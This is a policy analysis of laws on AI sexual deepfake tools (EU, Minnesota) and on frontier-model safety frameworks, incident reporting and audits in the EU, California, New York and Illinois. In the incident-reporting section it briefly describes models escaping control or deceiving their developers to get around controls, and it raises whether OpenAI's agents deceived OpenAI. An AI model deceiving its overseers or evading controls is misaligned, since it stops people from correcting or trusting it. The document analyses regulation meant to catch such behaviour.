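The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans companies from selling or supplying AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also bans them from supplying general image tools that foreseeably produce such images if the tools lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Deployers, as the AI Act defines them, may not use any AI system to make these images. Parallel bans cover child sexual abuse material.

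Most disputes will probably concern general image tools, such as an app for editing holiday photographs. A regulator would first ask whether ordinary users could repeatedly get the app to undress real people without significant technical modification. If so, the regulator would ask whether the company had done enough to prevent this and to correct any reported misuse. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The standard should therefore rise as the best developers improve their filters.

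The law's preamble lists cleaning the training data among the possible safeguards. Five companies promised in 2024 to do this "when appropriate", and it is now one way for every supplier in the EU to meet a legal duty. In a sense the pledge has hardened, although the preamble gives the spread of abusive tools as the reason for acting.

While the ban was still in draft, a piece in Tech Policy Press complained that the proposals didn't explain which safeguards would be enough, and called for developers to provide explanations that outside experts could test. The final text gives examples and a standard, but no measurable threshold for meeting it, and tools don't need approval before they go on sale. The Commission will supervise AI built into very large platforms, which should include Grok on X. Violations carry the AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual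 turnover.

Open-weight models were another worry. AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that developers who took proper precautions should not be liable when someone else bypassed them. The final text largely accepts this, since a developer's duties depend partly on how it releases the model. But a skilled user can still download a model with good safeguards and retrain it to remove them.

The ban on use also has a gap because the AI Act doesn't count people who use AI for purely personal purposes as deployers. The ban probably doesn't cover a man who makes a fake nude of his former partner at home, so national criminal law has to deal with him.

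### Minnesota's stricter ban

Minnesota's ban became law on 7 May 2026, the day the European negotiators reached their agreement, after 197 legislators voted for it and one against. A version of it had been before the legislature since 2025. As with the rules on human research, having a draft ready probably helped when the scandal came.

The law bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users alter a photo of an identifiable person to realistically show an intimate body part that the original did not. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use, and victims can sue for damages. MPR News (2026) reports an exception for cases that require technical or artistic skill. This roughly limits the ban to the danger AI has added, because skilled people could already fake a nude by hand. The exception might also cover some open-weight models, which take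 some skill to set up.

A careful company could fare very differently under the European and Minnesotan bans. Suppose users try a million times to undress people with an image generator, and its safeguards stop 99.9 per cent of the attempts. In Europe, the company might well have done enough to comply. If a Minnesota court read the state's law literally, the remaining 1,000 images could cost the company up to $500 million. A fine that large gives a company a strong reason to improve its safeguards, and an even stronger reason to withdraw the feature.

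xAI seems to have reacted in this way. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that the company changed Grok in the state after the law took effect on 1 August, while it was still fighting the law in court. This is more direct evidence of a rule changing a product than most of what researchers have found for voluntary pledges. It doesn't show how many lawful images the change also prevented.

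| | White House pledges | Take It Down Act | EU ban | Minnesota ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it target? | Training data and testing | People who publish images and platforms that leave them up | Tools made for this purpose or lacking adequate safeguards, and their use | Tools that let users make the images |
| Who checks? | No one | Prosecutors and the FTC | The Commission and national authorities | The state's attorney general, and victims who sue |
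| What does a breach cost? | Criticism, perhaps | Prison for publishers; $53,088 per violation for platforms | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | Up to $500,000 per use, plus damages |
| Does it act before someone makes an image? | Only if the company keeps its word | No | Yes | Yes, but a court put it on hold in October 2026 |

### The free-speech objection

xAI sued Minnesota on 27 July, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. The company called the law a "clumsy attempt to prohibit nudification" that could also cover shirtless men and harmless pictures in swimwear, according to TechSpot. It calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion.

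American courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. Such a law must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Minnesota says xAI has conceded that the state has a compelling interest. The argument is mainly about whether the law restricts more speech than necessary.

A law against sexual images can pass this test. In 2020 Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld an earlier state law against distributing private sexual images without consent. Masnick (2026) explains in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* that the court relied on the law's limits. The law covered only intentional distribution, applied only where the person shown had not consented and could reasonably expect privacy, and had seven exemptions, including for medicine, journalism and education. Masnick has no sympathy for nudify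 apps or Grok, but he thinks the new ban lacks that precision and is "ridiculously overbroad".

The state replies that legislatures are "not powerless to stop the tools" that spread these images, and it stresses how much child sexual abuse material products like Grok generate. Masnick objects that such material was already illegal and that the ban isn't limited to images of children. He is right about the ban's scope, but existing law hadn't stopped Grok from producing that material. A law aimed at tools can prevent an image from being made, which a law aimed at publication can't, but it restricts more speech, including pictures that nobody would ever have published.

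No court has settled the question. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the ban on 4 September because xAI hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm and had waited almost three months to sue. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports that the US Justice Department had filed in support of xAI, although it prosecutes people under the Take It Down Act. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put the ban on hold while xAI appeals. The court gave no reasons in its one-sentence order, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so the order isn't a ruling that the law is unconstitutional.

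European legislators anticipated the same objection, and their preamble calls the ban a justified and "closely tailored" limit on free expression. The ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people. It exempts cartoons, images made with consent, and pictures in which no intimate parts are visible, and it requires only reasonable safeguards from companies whose tools have other purposes. That reasoning would not bind American courts, but a state could borrow most of these limits to make its own ban more likely to survive in court. With those limits, though, a company could lawfully let users alter a stranger's photo to show that person in a bikini, as many of Grok's users did.

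Laws on political deepfakes have had a mixed record in court. In August 2025 a federal judge in California struck down two state laws on election deepfakes, one on free-speech grounds and the other because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. A Minnesota law that makes it a crime to spread certain deepfakes in the 90 days before an election has so far survived. A district judge refused to block it in January 2025. She found that one challenger, an influencer, lacked the right to sue because he labelled his videos as parody, and that the other, a state legislator, had waited too long, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reports that the Eighth Circuit also declined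 to block the law in February 2026 but let the challenge continue. X has sued separately over the law.

These cases are only a partial guide to sexual deepfakes. Political speech, including satire, gets especially strong protection, and a label can stop a fake speech from deceiving voters. A label does much less for a woman whose colleagues have seen a realistic picture of her naked, because the picture humiliates her even if they know it's fake. Courts therefore have less reason to think a milder remedy would be enough. Section 230 may also be a weaker defence for a company whose own model makes the image than for one that only hosts it.

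### Whether the harm has fallen

There is very little evidence on whether these laws reduce abuse. The European ban is only days old, and Minnesota's was in force for two months. The takedown duty has applied since May, but removals would show only that platforms were acting on requests, not that people were making fewer images. Complaints to the FTC are a poor measure too. The agency has planned a December event to teach librarians about the Act, and better publicity could increase complaints even if abuse was falling.

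Researchers could make the January estimates because Grok posted its images in public, but private apps leave no public record. They could repeat the CCDH's count on X, but a fall might only mean that users had moved elsewhere. The first man convicted under the Take It Down Act had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone. A better test would be to send the same requests, using photographs of consenting adults, to a wide range of apps inside and outside the EU, and to repeat them as regulators began to enforce the ban.

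## How company safety frameworks became law

Legislators can describe the images that a law against sexual deepfakes forbids, but it is much harder to specify in advance what a general-purpose model must not be able to do. They therefore borrowed an approach from AI developers, in which a developer tests its model for dangerous capabilities, publishes a safety framework explaining what it will do if it finds them, and reports serious incidents.

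### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. Each company chose its own thresholds and could rewrite its framework whenever it liked.

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 AI companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. The companies came from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Those without a framework agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France in February 2025. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that each company was to use its framework to examine a model's potential for misuse and state which severe risks it considered intolerable. The companies promised that in extreme cases they would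 "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't reduce the risk enough, according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024).

On paper, the Seoul promise is stronger than the American state laws that followed, none of which directly forbids the release of an intolerably dangerous model. But each company decided for itself what was intolerable, and nobody could penalise a breach. Compliance also seems to have been incomplete. In 2026 Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with frameworks like Anthropic's, fewer than the 16 original signatories, and more companies had signed by then. Some signatories may have published documents that Williams and Freund didn't consider similar.

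### Europe's path from ethics to the AI Act

The European Union began with voluntary ethical guidelines. In April 2019 an expert group that the European Commission had set up published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The guidelines had four principles, including the prevention of harm, and seven requirements, such as human oversight and technical robustness. More than 450 organisations and individuals signed up to test the checklist they included.

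Molavi Vasse'i (2019), in *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, called the guidelines a "procrastination of effective law enforcement". She estimated that half of the 52 experts who wrote them spoke for industry, while fewer than ten represented consumers or human rights. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, had worked with a colleague on "red lines", which included autonomous weapons, scoring citizens' behaviour, automated face recognition and AI that hides what it is. By Metzinger's account, industry members pushed to remove the term "red lines", and the final text used "critical concerns" instead.

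Industry's objections in 2019 kept those four red lines out of the guidelines, but three of them returned in some form in the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act bans social scoring, limits live face recognition by police in public places, and requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. It doesn't cover autonomous weapons because it excludes military uses.

Several of the guidelines' seven requirements became duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those companies use to choose among job applicants. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the amendment that banned sexual deepfake tools also postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The requirements will therefore have taken more than eight and a half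 years to become binding. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on whether technical standards were ready, but the Council and the European Parliament insisted on fixed dates.

The delay matters less for misuse because the high-risk rules mainly protect people from systems that work badly in ordinary use. The amendment also gave companies with generative AI already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking its output as artificial, four months later than planned. The mark can help people recognise a deepfake, but someone who wants to deceive them may remove it.

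The Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which has applied since August 2025, is more relevant to misuse. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, including by attacking them, and reduce any "systemic risks" they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Companies that sign the code can use it to show compliance, while those that refuse, as Meta did, have to do so another way. Signatories must write a safety framework covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They still decide how much risk is acceptable, but must justify this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

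The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had this power for only four months, which is little time to investigate a company and impose a fine. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile.

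### Three American states

California's legislature first tried to go much further than a duty to publish, passing SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training and undergo outside audits, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Fines for a first offence could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $50 million if that cost was $500 million.

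Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, warning that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The model that Urbina's team used to design toxic molecules supports his point. But the law he signed a year later, SB 53, also covers only the largest general-purpose models.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) says the newer bill takes "a very light-touch approach". To win over opponents, the bill's sponsors dropped independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it or asked for changes.

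California's *SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that major developers had already made voluntary safety frameworks an "industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. New York's legislature used almost the same words. Legislators used the voluntary frameworks as a model for the law, and the gaps in reporting gave them a reason to make the frameworks compulsory.

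New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher bill, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version in March 2026. It follows California's law closely and has much smaller fines than the original bill.

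The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) adds a dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers. The office can impose further reporting and publication duties without a new legislative vote. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in New York. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement mostly covers owners, addresses and contacts, and doesn't have to include evidence that the model is safe.

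Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as modelled largely on the other two laws. It was the first to require independent audits.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | General-purpose models, with extra duties normally above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | General-purpose models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
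| When does it apply? | From August 2025; fines from August 2026 | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| How soon must developers report an incident? | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger |
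| Who checks the framework? | The AI Office | No routine outside check; the attorney general can sue | No required audit; a state office oversees the law and the attorney general can sue | An independent auditor, every year; the attorney general can sue |
| What is the maximum fine? | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

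### What happened to incident reporting

The Seoul commitments asked companies to be suitably open with outsiders, including governments, but set no deadline for reporting an incident. California's law gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident to report it. The New York and Illinois laws give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal investigation.

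While the deadlines became stricter, the definition of an incident became narrower. New York's original bill included events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt. California's sponsors also limited several categories to incidents that cause actual harm. All three states now require reports of four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
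- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

If thieves copied a frontier model's weights, these provisions would therefore not require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt. By then the thieves could have been using the model without safeguards for months. The European code asks signatories to report such a theft within five days.

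The definition of catastrophic risk excludes most misuse. Like the July FRONTIER Act, the three states set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A hack that a criminal closely directs doesn't meet that last condition, however much damage it does. The European code covers hacking whether or not a person directs it.

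If 1,000 fraudsters exploited the same flaw in a model and each stole $2 million, the total loss would be $2 billion, but the developer would have nothing to report because no single fraud would come close to the threshold. Gomez and others compared the Californian and European rules and found no mechanism for adding up related incidents and no duty to report near misses, according to Schwab and colleagues. Even the July attack on Hugging Face might not have had to be reported in California. Nobody is known to have been hurt and the company sought $100 million, so a duty to report would depend on whether OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

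Developers first judge whether an event counts as reportable, although members of the public can also submit reports. In California and New York, every frontier developer must report these events, but the fines apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. A smaller developer that failed to report would break the law without risking those fines.

The incident reports are confidential. California's first anonymised summary is due in January 2027, New York's in January 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Until the summaries are published, outsiders will find it hard to tell how often developers report incidents or whether officials act on the reports.

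### Who writes the standard

All three state laws require a large developer to follow its own framework. SB 53 lists ten topics the framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, outside testing and protection of model weights. But the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to the Assembly committee's analysis. A developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, and a weak approach may satisfy the law if the developer describes it honestly. New York's law is slightly stricter because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic.

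Holding companies to their own frameworks can penalise the company that promises more. Suppose A's framework promises not to release a model if outside testers find that it substantially helps novices make a biological weapon. B's framework promises only to take such findings into account. Testers find that both companies' models give this help, and both companies release them anyway. A has broken the law and could face a fine of up to $1 million, while B has probably complied. A's lawyers may well advise it to copy B's wording.

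SB 53 lets a company change its safety framework, but the company must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, and it would not have required the company to keep that commitment.

One reasonable argument for this design is that researchers still lack reliable tests for many dangers, so a detailed standard written into a statute could be wrong or soon go out of date. Another is that published frameworks let outsiders compare companies and criticise the weaker ones. Large developers must now publish a framework, and it is illegal to make a materially false statement about following it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. These requirements partly counter the incentive that lawsuits can give companies to promise less.

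Even so, the legal duty is mainly to have a framework and follow it, and companies still largely decide what it contains. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment. The EU's law goes further because companies must assess and reduce systemic risks regardless of what they commit to in their frameworks, and the AI Office can decide that their measures aren't enough.

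California's fines are also small. Only companies with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a company's annual revenue. Older laws still matter because the state's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the company's internal policies, whereas SB 53 penalises breaches of the framework a company has to publish.

### The audit requirement

Outside audits make it more likely that someone will notice when a company breaks its promises. Legislators tried several times to require them. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included audits, and SB 53's sponsors dropped a plan to start them in 2030. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 also required annual audits. The March amendments removed that requirement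 before it took effect.

Illinois finally enacted the audit requirement: the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material failures to comply and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

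Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audits as a move from transparency to verification. Auditors verify compliance but don't have to judge whether a framework is strong enough to prevent harm. Company B in the example could pass every year, much as a chemical company could pass a Responsible Care audit with a modest plan. Developers also choose and pay their auditors, so the doubts about the independence of the FRONTIER Act's verifiers apply here too.

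MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives people who work on AI safety about a year and a half to build up the necessary expertise. California returned to the subject in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills that set out a framework for independent audits of AI systems.

Illinois's audits could affect the whole country. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). People elsewhere can also read a framework published for Illinois, and a developer would find it awkward to admit following it only in Illinois.

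Researchers disagree about whether European rules will spread in the same way. Schwab and colleagues cite one argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and provide the extra documents only in Europe. They also cite a reply that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much. The reply is more convincing for safeguards that developers build in during training than for filters that run alongside the model, which are easier to switch off in countries that don't require them.

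### How binding rules can be undone

The first binding American rule on frontier models lasted less than 15 months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models tell the government about their training plans, their safety test results and how they protected the model weights. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

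Biden created the reporting duty by executive order, so Trump could end it without a vote in Congress. But the order's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations now appears in all three state laws.

State laws can also be short-lived. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems. The state delayed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that mainly requires companies to tell people when they use AI in certain important decisions.

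Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on such laws to a tax and spending bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump signed an executive order telling officials to challenge state AI laws in court and attach conditions to some federal funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade judges, put financial pressure on the states or get Congress to act. It has pressed Congress for a single national law, partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and sent its recommendations in March 2026. However, the three frontier AI proposals that Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared in December would leave stronger state laws in place.

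California and New York let their officials accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own if it is at least as strict, and California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California also bars its cities and counties from adopting rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. If Congress overrode the state laws with a weaker one, developers could be freed from state duties without taking on equivalent federal ones.
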